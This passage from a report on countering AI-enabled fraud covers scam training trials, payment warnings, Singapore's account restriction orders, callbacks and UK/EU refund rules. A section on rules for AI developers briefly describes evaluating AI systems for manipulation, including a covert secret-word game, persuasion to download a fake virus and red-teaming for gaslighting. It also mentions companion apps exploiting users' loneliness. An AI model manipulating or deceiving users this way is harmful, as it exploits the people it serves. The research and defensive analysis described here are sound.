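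The lesson's subject may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses 17 test emails that a university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. But clicking and then seeing the lesson also seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that nothing bad happens. This increase largely disappeared when the lesson discussed emotions and mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious messages, but grew slightly when the lesson pointed out suspicious features in the email.

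That result favours teaching people about influence over teaching them to spot fakes. It is weak evidence, though, because each lesson was paired with its own test email. With only 17 pairs, a lesson could look effective because of its email.

### Practising on imitation scams

People might learn more from a scam they have to resist than from written advice. This idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in 1961. According to the theory, people who see a weakened form of a persuasive attack, along with a rebuttal, will better resist the full-strength version.

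In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) applied the theory to a phone game they designed. Players make choices in simulated scams and then learn about the tactic behind each one, such as false authority, urgency, or a small request that grows into a large one. In a trial with 3,000 people in India, one group played the game for about 15 minutes, a second spent about 10 minutes on ordinary awareness videos and safety tips, and a third played an unrelated game.

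All three groups then judged five scams and five genuine situations. The people who had played ShieldUp! improved most at identifying scams, an effect Roy and colleagues describe as moderate. The effect was smaller for the group given videos and tips. Both groups also became more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as discounts and cashback rewards.

After 21 days the extra suspicion had gone, but the improvement at spotting scams remained. But only the game and awareness groups took the later test, so it didn't measure how much better they still were than untrained people.

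The temporary suspicion illustrates a common objection to these defences, that honest requests can also be urgent or emotional. A person trained to distrust urgency may ignore a real call from her bank or from a son in trouble. But *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* (2021) reports that a training session of four and a half minutes made Americans better at detecting fraud without reducing their trust in genuine messages. The training covered impersonation of the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, but it also helped against messages falsely claiming to be from Amazon. Its effect faded over time, and what people learned about emails did not carry over to letters or texts.

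Reminders can make the effect of fraud education last longer. In an experiment with a representative sample of American adults, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* found that brief online lessons still helped after three months, but only if people got a reminder.

*Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes the most encouraging trial, which measured what happened to people's money. The 27,162 participants in Uganda all used mobile money, a service for sending and storing money by phone. The trained group played an audio game on an ordinary phone, in which a couple who run a small business face scams and the player must quickly decide what they should do. The game taught a three-step routine: stop under pressure, check through a trusted channel, then refuse, hang up or report. It took 18 minutes on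 average, according to GASA's *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, and 93% of those who started it finished both levels.

Bird and Mazer report that trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud six to nine months later. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* instead reports that the share of people who lost money to fraud fell by 1.4 percentage points to 5.7%. That is also a drop of about 20%, so Bird and Mazer's figure may refer to the number of victims rather than the amount lost. On these numbers, about 70 people would need to take the training to prevent one of them from losing money.

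The losses were self-reported, and people who have just been trained may want to say that the training helped. Two other results reduce that concern. Complaints to Uganda's regulator, which Bird and Mazer tracked separately, rose among trained users who also got text-message reminders. Trained users also saved more through mobile money, which suggests that the game hadn't simply frightened them away from it. The same text messages had no measurable effect on people who hadn't played the game.

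The trial does not show which step of the routine was responsible for its effect. Trained users may have become better at staying calm, or they may have stayed just as frightened but remembered to check. Only the first would strictly be a defence against psychological influence.

From March to August 2026, close to 5,000 people in Singapore took part in practice phone calls in which automated callers followed real scripts used by criminals who impersonate government officials, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Participation alone doesn't show that people will hang up on a real fraudster. But the exercise avoids one weakness of classroom training, because people have to respond to a voice on their own phone.

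### Warnings and pauses before a payment

A bank can warn a customer just before she sends money, so she doesn't have to remember a lesson from months ago. But people see so many warnings that they stop reading them. Only 33% of British adults said they read fraud warnings before paying, in a survey reported in The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail*. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests showing fewer warnings and saving them for risky payments.

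Showing warnings only on the riskiest payments could lead more fraud victims to read them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten of a bank's 10,000 payments are fraudulent. If the bank shows a warning every time and a third of customers read it, about three of the ten victims will read it. If the bank warns only the 200 customers whose payments look riskiest, it may reach just six of the victims. But if 80% of those customers read the rarer warning, about five victims will read it, and the other 9,800 customers won't be interrupted.

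The wording of a warning also matters. BioCatch's *Scam prevention* reports that the British regulator expects banks to tell customers that the intended recipient is probably a fraudster, not just that the payment might be a scam. Unlike general advice to be careful, such a specific warning contradicts the scam's false premise. In the experiments with deepfaked confessions, a warning about the particular video worked better than a general one.

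Some banks combine a warning with a question. When a customer of Santander UK says she is buying something through Facebook Marketplace, the bank asks whether she has seen the item in person, according to BioCatch's *Future of friction in payments*. If she answers no, the bank refuses the payment and advises her to check the item first. The refusal can stop a purchase even if she ignores the warning. A fraudster could coach her to answer yes, but he would have to persuade her to lie to her bank, which might make her suspicious.

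Warnings can also hurt victims. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* found that British banks under a voluntary code introduced in 2019 were refusing refunds because victims had ignored warnings. Britain has since made reimbursement mandatory, subject to conditions. But wherever an ignored warning lets a bank avoid a refund, the bank has a reason to display warnings whether or not they work.

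A pause does not depend on the customer reading anything. It gives her fear time to subside and may give her a chance to learn the truth. In the bail call, a few hours would probably have been enough, because the son would have woken up and answered his phone. But the Arup employee had a week and kept paying. A pause is also unlikely to help much in a romance fraud that has lasted months, unless somebody uses the time to talk to the victim.

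The survey reported by The Paypers found that 75% of British adults think delays of up to 72 hours are ineffective at preventing fraud. The survey measured opinion, and Tunic Pay has a commercial interest in showing that banks' present methods fail. People who have never been defrauded may also underestimate how much a delay would help them. In *Authorised Payment Fraud*, a guide for governments, Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026) decline to judge which measures work, because success often depends on many other conditions. Banks could settle part of the question with a trial in which they randomly chose which suspicious payments to delay and counted how many customers cancelled.

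### Software that listens for a scam

Phone software could listen to a call for signs of a scam, such as a claim of authority followed by a demand for secrecy and immediate payment, and warn the user during the call. Unlike a voice-clone detector, it would work equally well if the fraudster used his own voice. It also would not depend on a frightened person remembering their training.

A defence that detects urgency would also flag genuine emergencies, so urgency is a good reason to check a request but not to refuse it. Suppose nine in ten calls in which a relative urgently asks for money are genuine. Labelling every such call a scam would be wrong nine times out of ten. Advising the user to hang up and ring the relative's usual number would be reasonable every time, and in a genuine emergency it would take only a minute or two.

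Such software would work better against frauds that rely on threats than against those that rely on friendship. In the tests by Gressel and colleagues, safety filters that could catch threatening tax scams missed the friendly stages of romance baiting. A phone that analysed single calls would have the same difficulty.

Monitoring conversations also reduces privacy, because the software would have to listen to every call to catch the few that are fraudulent. Analysing the sound on the phone itself and keeping no recording would reduce the risk of leaks, although the other person on the line might still object. To catch a slow fraud, the software would need to read weeks of private messages, which would be much more intrusive and would provide a much weaker signal.

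According to the Singapore Police Force, major retail banks in Singapore now send a notification through their own app when they ring a customer. This gives customers a way to check a call that doesn't depend on listening to it. If someone claiming to be from the bank calls and no notification appears, the customer has reason to be suspicious, however frightening the caller is. The check helps only if she knows to look for the notification, and only against callers who impersonate a bank that uses the system.

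### Victims who keep paying

Some victims keep sending money after police tell them they are being defrauded. Singapore passed the Protection from Scams Act for such people in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 July that year. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) explains that police can order banks to restrict a person's account if the person is likely to send money to a scammer, or to withdraw cash or borrow for the scammer. Police consider whether the person has already sent money and whether the person is still in contact with the scammer.

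An order is a last resort and lasts 30 days, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. Police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of six months. One case the government cited in support of the law was that of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

Police have rarely used the power. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 orders by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in effect. Police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, and two had reached the limit of five extensions.

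By comparison, the police recorded 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, and the victim made the transfer in 80.8% of them. Police and their partners also say they helped victims avoid at least S$127.1 million in losses in those six months by intervening during scams. Correcting the false premise is therefore probably enough for many victims, who stop once somebody credible tells them the truth.

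The cases of the 12 people under restriction orders suggest that it isn't always enough. If a fraud worked only because the victim believed its false premise, the evidence the police present should end it. Police renewed two of the orders for the fifth time about five months after issuing them, presumably because they still saw a risk. These victims may still have felt the attachment or fear that the fraudster created after they stopped believing his story.

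Another interpretation is that these victims still believe the story. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) describes the law's targets as people "who insist they are not being scammed" despite the evidence, so they apparently still accept the false premise.

Keeping the belief can even seem reasonable to the victim. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that her fiancé is real, after a year of daily messages. She thinks the police would call 95% of fake fiancés fake, but would also call 5% of real ones fake. After hearing their warning, she should still be about 84% sure that he is real. Her error is the original 99%, which is based only on what he has told her.

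Fraudsters can also undermine a warning before the victim hears it. In Singapore they often pose as police officers, so a real officer who calls to discuss a victim's bank account may sound like another impostor. The police plan to pilot a single number prefix for their calls later this year, which should make real calls easier to recognise.

The two readings are hard to separate because affection may be what keeps the woman so confident. She wants the fiancé to exist, so she gives his explanations more weight than they deserve. In that case, the psychological influence works by protecting her false belief from evidence, and it doesn't have to last after she stops believing he is real.

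Some victims may pay without fully believing the story or feeling any attachment. The Singapore police describe fake investment sites where customers are told to pay repeated "fees" or "taxes" before they can withdraw their money. If a site shows a balance of S$100,000 and charges S$10,000 to release it, paying is worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the site is genuine. A customer could therefore agree with the police that the site is probably fake and still pay.

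The published figures on restriction orders can't show which explanation fits which person, and this matters because each calls for a different response. Someone who believes the story needs better evidence, such as proof that the fiancé's photographs are of somebody else. Someone who pays for the sake of the relationship may need company more than proof. Someone gambling on getting their money back needs to know how rarely paying another fee recovers it.

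There is also evidence that people can become less susceptible to scams after being defrauded. *Calling all fraud fighters* describes a randomised trial with 2,253 people, which researchers and the United States Postal Inspection Service ran to prevent repeat mail fraud. They mailed messages tailored to the vulnerabilities that lead victims to respond, then tracked for four months who responded to further scams. The paper reports that people who were sent the messages were less likely to respond than people who were sent nothing.

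For most victims, restricting accounts can be defended against the objection that adults may spend their money as they wish, including on a partner others distrust. The mother in the bail call wanted to free her son, not to pay a fraudster, so a bank that stopped her transfer would be helping her do what she wanted. This defence is weaker when a victim understands that she is probably being defrauded and chooses to pay anyway. The state can still argue that her money finances a criminal business, but it can no longer claim to be carrying out her wishes.

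Singapore's law limits the intrusion but doesn't remove it. Ten of the 12 people had to ask to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police approved their requests. The government has decided not to prioritise more flexible restrictions, such as a cap on transfers, because banks said these would require significant changes to their systems. Once the last extension expires, a victim who hasn't changed her mind can resume paying.

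### Rules for AI developers

AI companies can act before a fraudster contacts anyone, by making their systems less likely or less able to manipulate people. El-Sayed and colleagues propose addressing one manipulative technique at a time, such as fearmongering or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality). Developers would first measure whether a system uses the technique, then try to reduce its use.

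One existing test is a text game in which an AI system has to get its partner to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. El-Sayed and colleagues were developing tests in which a system tries to persuade people to do something harmless, such as download a fake virus. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, for instance by repeatedly prompting it to gaslight them. Developers can use the resulting conversations to train a classifier, software that flags similar passages. They can also instruct the system not to manipulate people, train it on human ratings of its answers, or look for signs of manipulation in its internal workings.

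El-Sayed and colleagues would start with the mechanisms most likely to damage a person's decision-making. They rank deception and manipulative strategies highest, trust and rapport in the middle, and personalisation lowest. They reason that tailoring a good argument to someone's interests does no harm in itself, though they add that personalisation can make deception more effective.

That order makes sense for a chatbot advising its own user, but it doesn't suit romance fraud, where the fraudster spends weeks building rapport through personal messages and the manipulation may not become visible until he asks for money. A developer who followed the ranking would deal last with the techniques that make up most of the conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering is "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it.

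A deeper objection is that nobody can define manipulation precisely enough to detect it. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence while shaming the client about his body. Narwane and colleagues see a similar difficulty with chatbots, because the friendly, easy style that makes them helpful can also mislead people about what they are talking to.

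Even without a settled general definition, developers can test for specific acts, such as inventing a danger or threatening to end a conversation unless the user complies. Such tests work less well when the harm builds up slowly. Narwane and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine interactions over long periods and researchers to develop reliable ways to detect when a user is becoming dependent. But these audits raise the same privacy problem as software that reads private messages, and they would cover people's most intimate conversations.

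The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation in Article 5, separately from the labelling duties in Article 50. The 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues covered AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applied only if a system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

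The draft put deceptive and manipulative techniques under one prohibition, which could therefore cover both a cloned voice and a campaign of emotional pressure. It applied to systems with either the objective or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company could not avoid the prohibition simply by denying bad intent. Proving the effect would be harder, because a regulator would have to show that a person would have decided differently without the technique. The experiments on fraud have so far failed to settle that question.

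A ban like this adds little against fraudsters, who are already breaking the law and can run a modified open-weight model that no developer monitors. It could matter more for companies that profit from influencing their own users. For example, the maker of a companion app that exploits users' loneliness to sell subscriptions has a known address and revenue to lose, and it keeps conversation records that investigators could examine.

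## Should defences be organised by content, by influence or by the action requested?

A firm can organise its defences by the action requested, for example by requiring staff to call a known number before they pay into any new account, whether the request came in a cloned voice, a forged letter or an honest email. Staff then only have to notice that someone wants money sent to a new account. They don't have to decide whether a voice is synthetic, as they would if they relied on spotting fakes, or whether the caller is manipulating them, as most training expects. The rule still applies when a fraudster forges nothing and doesn't rush anyone, because he has to ask for the money.

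### Four controls and how they fail

In a callback, the simplest form of independent verification, the person who gets a request ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender on a number she already had. Ashraf lists three ways this can fail. The victim may check through a channel that is not independent of the fraudster's, such as the phone number in his email. The fraudster may control the line she calls and have a cloned voice answer, as in the invented case of the accounts clerk. Or pressure may keep her from checking at all.

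Ashraf has coded only one fraud, so his list can't show which failure is most common. Suppressing the check is probably the easiest for a fraudster, because he only has to tell an employee to keep quiet, whereas redirecting a phone line takes skill or an accomplice. A firm can make that instruction less effective by making callbacks compulsory, since an employee who rings her finance chief because the rules require it isn't accusing him of anything. If he has also promised never to waive the rule, a request to skip it shows her that the caller is an impostor.

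A callback confirms who is asking, but not whether their story is true. It would not help against "Anna", the invented engineer, because the attacker would answer her phone.

A family code word, which any relative who calls in trouble must give, tests identity without a second call. The mother in the bail call might forget to ask for it, or excuse her son for forgetting it in a police cell. The fraudster could also avoid the test by posing as the lawyer, who would have no reason to know the word. A question about a shared memory, like the one that ended the Ferrari call, needs no preparation, but someone who has read the family's messages may know the answer.

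Many firms require a second person to approve large payments. Ashraf wants each approver to verify the request separately, and argues that deceiving two people at once is much harder than deceiving one. The benefit depends on how independent the approvers are. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good impersonation fools 30% of employees. If two employees check separately, it fools both of them 9% of the time. But if the second approves without checking in 80% of cases because she trusts the first, the fraud succeeds about 26% of the time, close to the 30% rate with one approver.

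The Arup fraudsters told other employees to attend the fake meeting, so a second approver could easily have been someone who was also there. Fraudsters can also split a payment to stay below the approval limit. A firm can prevent this by applying the limit to the total it sends to a new account.

In a payee-name check, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the account. The check can fail if an impostor explains the mismatch in advance, for example by saying that the court uses an agent to collect bail. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), banks in the euro area have had to offer the check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and those in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027.

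Banks and police can sometimes stop a payment after the victim has accepted the story. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* reports that authorities in Singapore and Oman blocked a US$6.6 million transfer after criminals impersonated a supplier to a commodity trading firm. In Macao, police at an anti-fraud event discovered that criminals posing as public officials had convinced a participant to send nearly US$372,000 for a supposed fraud investigation. The police stepped in before the money left. INTERPOL chose these cases as successes, so they don't show how often such interventions work, and the Macao victim seems to have met the police by chance.

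### Public advice to wait and check

On 19 October 2026, INTERPOL launched a campaign about deepfake scams with the slogan "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait." The campaign advises people to stay calm, discuss the situation with others, hang up on unsolicited calls and contact the person through a known channel (WAM, *INTERPOL launches public awareness campaign highlighting risk of AI deepfake scam*, 2026). It also recommends agreeing on a safe word with close family or friends.

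People need both waiting, which is a defence against pressure, and validating, which is a control on the action. A mother who waits without a plan to check may just worry, and one who knows how to check may be too frightened to stop and do it.

Little of this advice depends on spotting a fake. Toshinobu Yasuhira, the director of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre, said that AI was removing familiar warning signs such as spelling mistakes and clumsy formatting. The Cyprus Mail reports that police in Cyprus told people not to trust appearances, even when a caller seems familiar, and to be suspicious of anyone who discourages them from contacting others.

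JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) similarly advises people at work to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel and follow the firm's approval procedures. A firm can enforce these steps by holding a payment until someone has completed them, whereas a family has to remember to follow them.

INTERPOL's advice is weaker for online relationships. INTERPOL suggests looking at the person's public information and checking whether the profile photos came from somewhere else. But "Anna" never sent a photo, and a patient fraudster can build a public profile.

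The best evidence for a routine of this kind comes from the Ugandan trial of an audio game. But the players practised the routine, which is different from seeing a slogan or a short video.

### An invented example with 1,000 targets

Suppose fraudsters call 1,000 people using cloned voices of their relatives. If 40% of them accept the false premise, and 25% of those pay before checking, 100 people pay. All the figures in the table are invented.

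| Defence | Accept the premise | Pay before checking, among those who accept | People who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 100 |
| Content defence lowers acceptance | 30% | 25% | 75 |
| Influence defence lowers payment | 40% | 15% | 60 |
| Both | 30% | 15% | 45 |
| Both, and a pause lowers acceptance further | 25% | 15% | About 38 |
| Content defence, but criminals switch to a plain phone script | 36% | 25% | 90 |
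| Callback alone | 40% | 25%, but the callback stops 80% of these payments | 20 |

The figure of 75 is based on the assumption that people who still believe the call are no more likely to pay than believers were before. That may be too optimistic, because the 100 people who no longer believe it were probably the least convinced, and perhaps only 10% of them would have paid. The content defence would then prevent only 10 payments, and 90 people would still pay.

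The drop from 100 to 60 requires training or warnings to make believers less likely to pay in haste, without changing what they believe. The figure of 45 is based on the assumption that each defence removes the same proportion of payments whether or not the other is in place. A pause may helpfully violate this assumption, because it can reduce acceptance as well as haste.

The figure of 90 is based on the assumption that criminals replace cloned voices with a plain script that 36% of people accept. The content defence then prevents 10 payments instead of 25. Fraud records suggest, but don't prove, that criminals switch methods like this. Switching matters much less for the influence defence. If only 15% of the people who believe the plain script pay, it gets money from 54 people.

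The callback looks best mainly because the example assumes that it stops 80% of payments. If callbacks expose the fraud nine times out of ten, about 89% of the people who would have paid have to make one to reach that figure. If only half of them do, 55 people still pay, which is more than with the content and influence defences combined. The callback's success therefore depends heavily on whether people use it, which a firm can insist on more easily than a family can.

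Switching to a plain script wouldn't help the criminals much against callbacks, because ringing the real relative exposes either kind of lie. If callbacks still prevented 80% of the payments, 18 of the 90 people would pay.

Callbacks also delay honest requests, which the example leaves out. A firm can limit these delays by requiring callbacks only for large payments and new accounts, but fraudsters can then design requests to fit the exemptions.

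### Who gets a refund

Refund rules also favour some ways of organising defences over others, because whoever bears the loss has a reason to prevent it. Under current EU law, refunds depend mostly on who made the payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerns a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link that seemed to come from the sales platform but led to a fake version of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about €700.

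The bank refused to refund her, claiming she had been grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026 the Court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money from her later if it can prove gross negligence.

If the thief had persuaded her to send the €700 herself, that right would not have applied, even if the counterfeit website had been the same. Customers bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, largely because scammers persuaded them to make the payments, according to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). That is about €2.1 billion of the €2.5 billion total.

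Britain has extended refunds to payments that victims make themselves. The rules took effect on 7 October 2024 and cover all types of authorised payment fraud, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains. They apply whether the fraudster deceived the victim about who would get the money or what it was for. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay, and the bank that received the money covers half.

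The bank can deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. Those limits still stood in October 2026, according to *APP scam reimbursement* (Yurday, 2026). The rules exclude international payments and money that a victim sends to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then pays to the fraudster from there.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation is narrower. The compromise text of April 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives a consumer a full refund if someone impersonated her own bank through communication channels attributed to that bank. To qualify, she must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the version the Council adopted in October keeps these conditions.

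The next table applies both sets of rules to three invented cases. In each case, the victim is a consumer who reported the fraud promptly, was not grossly negligent and paid by domestic bank transfer.

| Case | Refund under British rules | Refund under the planned EU right |
|---|---|---|
| A caller using what looks like her bank's number persuades her to move 9,000 to a "safe account" | At least £8,900 | €9,000 |
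| A caller with her son's cloned voice asks for 6,000 for bail | At least £5,900 | None |
| "Anna" borrows 3,000 for a hospital bill | At least £2,900 | None |

In the romance case, the British victim meant to pay "Anna", but she gets a refund because "Anna" deceived her about what the money was for. However, "Anna" claims to work abroad, and if the account number she gives is foreign, the British rules don't apply.

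The EU victim might have another way to recover her money. Under the April text, a bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it lets the payment through anyway, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently. So if the bank already knew that other romance-fraud victims had paid into the same account, it might have to refund her, even though nobody had impersonated the bank. Neither an unusual payment nor a failed name check would be enough on its own to create this duty, presumably because honest payments can also be unusual or carry the wrong name.

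British refunds are therefore organised around the action, while the EU's new right depends on whose identity the fraudster forged. The EU approach has some logic, because a bank can protect its own phone numbers and messages but can't control what a stranger tells a customer in private. But the customer's bank handles the payment in all three cases, and the receiving bank provides the fraudster's account. The British regulator makes receiving banks pay half of the refund, partly to give them an incentive to detect such accounts.

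A broad right to refunds might make people less careful. To discourage this, the regulator allows the £100 deduction and an exception for gross negligence, which it describes as a "significant degree of carelessness". For example, customers can lose the refund if they ignore, through gross negligence, a specific warning that a payment is probably a scam. Neither the exception nor the deduction applies to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. Banks therefore don't have to prove psychological exploitation to decide that a fraud is covered, but they may have to assess the victim's state of mind to decide whether an exception applies.

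EU lawmakers also give duties to companies outside banking. The April text would require very large online platforms to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for evidence that they are authorised, and to reject advertisers who don't supply it. This could block an advertisement for a fake fund without anyone deciding whether the celebrity recommending it is a deepfake. Hosting companies that ignore reports of fraudulent content could have to compensate banks for related refunds.

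The EU rules aren't law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. The Paypers expects the refund rules to apply from between November 2028 and January 2029 if Parliament approves them and they are published in early 2027. The rules would also reverse part of the Court's ruling by letting a bank that had good reason to suspect gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding an unauthorised payment.

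Neither system would protect a large company deceived in the way Arup was. Britain's covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, and the EU's impersonation right covers only consumers. Large firms have to rely mainly on their own controls.

### Matching the defence to the attack

No single principle works best against every attack in this table.

| Attack | Most useful principle | Reason |
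|---|---|---|
| Altered identity card that fools face-matching software | Content | The fraudster has no person to influence at that stage |
| Sexual images made without consent | Content | The images do harm even if nobody believes them |
| Fake executive or supplier who requests a payment | Action | Callbacks and separate approvals work against both forgeries and plain lies |
| Caller who poses as a relative or a bank | Action | The victim can usually find a number for the real one |
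| Online advertisement for a fake investment | Action | The platform can check whether the advertiser has authorisation |
| Romance fraud | Influence, backed by payment controls | A callback reaches the fraudster, so someone else has to challenge the story |
| Blackmail with a genuine recording | Influence | The threat is real, so checking it doesn't remove the fear |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Influence | There may be no forgery and no single request to block |

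Ashraf's claim that defence must move to the victim's decision fits the impersonation frauds in the table well. A mother who rings her son to check doesn't need to know how good voice cloning has become. At Arup, the fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office, so a compulsory check before the first transfer would probably have saved most or all of the money.

But "decision" covers several different things in Ashraf's proposal, which he calls Calm, Check, Confirm. Calm is a pause of at least five minutes before any high-value payment, meant to help the victim think. A five-minute pause would have achieved little in the Arup fraud, which lasted a week. Check is a callback, which gives the victim better evidence. Confirm requires two people to approve the payment, so the decision is no longer the victim's alone.

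Ashraf recognises that a procedure which requires calm thinking will fail when a fraudster creates panic. That is a good reason to prefer controls that the victim can't skip, such as a payment system that won't release money until a second person has checked the request separately. Such a control restricts the action, so it works even if the victim's judgement doesn't improve.

His claim is too broad if it means content defences no longer matter. He relies on people's poor record at spotting fakes, which doesn't show that software can't help. And in identity-check fraud or fake sexual images, the victim may not make any decision that a defence could protect.

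Ashraf also predicts that organisations with a compulsory pause will suffer fewer successful frauds than similar ones without it, but nobody has tested this. Firms that adopt such a rule probably take other precautions too, so comparing them with other firms would exaggerate the rule's effect. A large company could measure the effect more accurately by introducing the rule first in randomly chosen offices and sending fake payment requests to every office.
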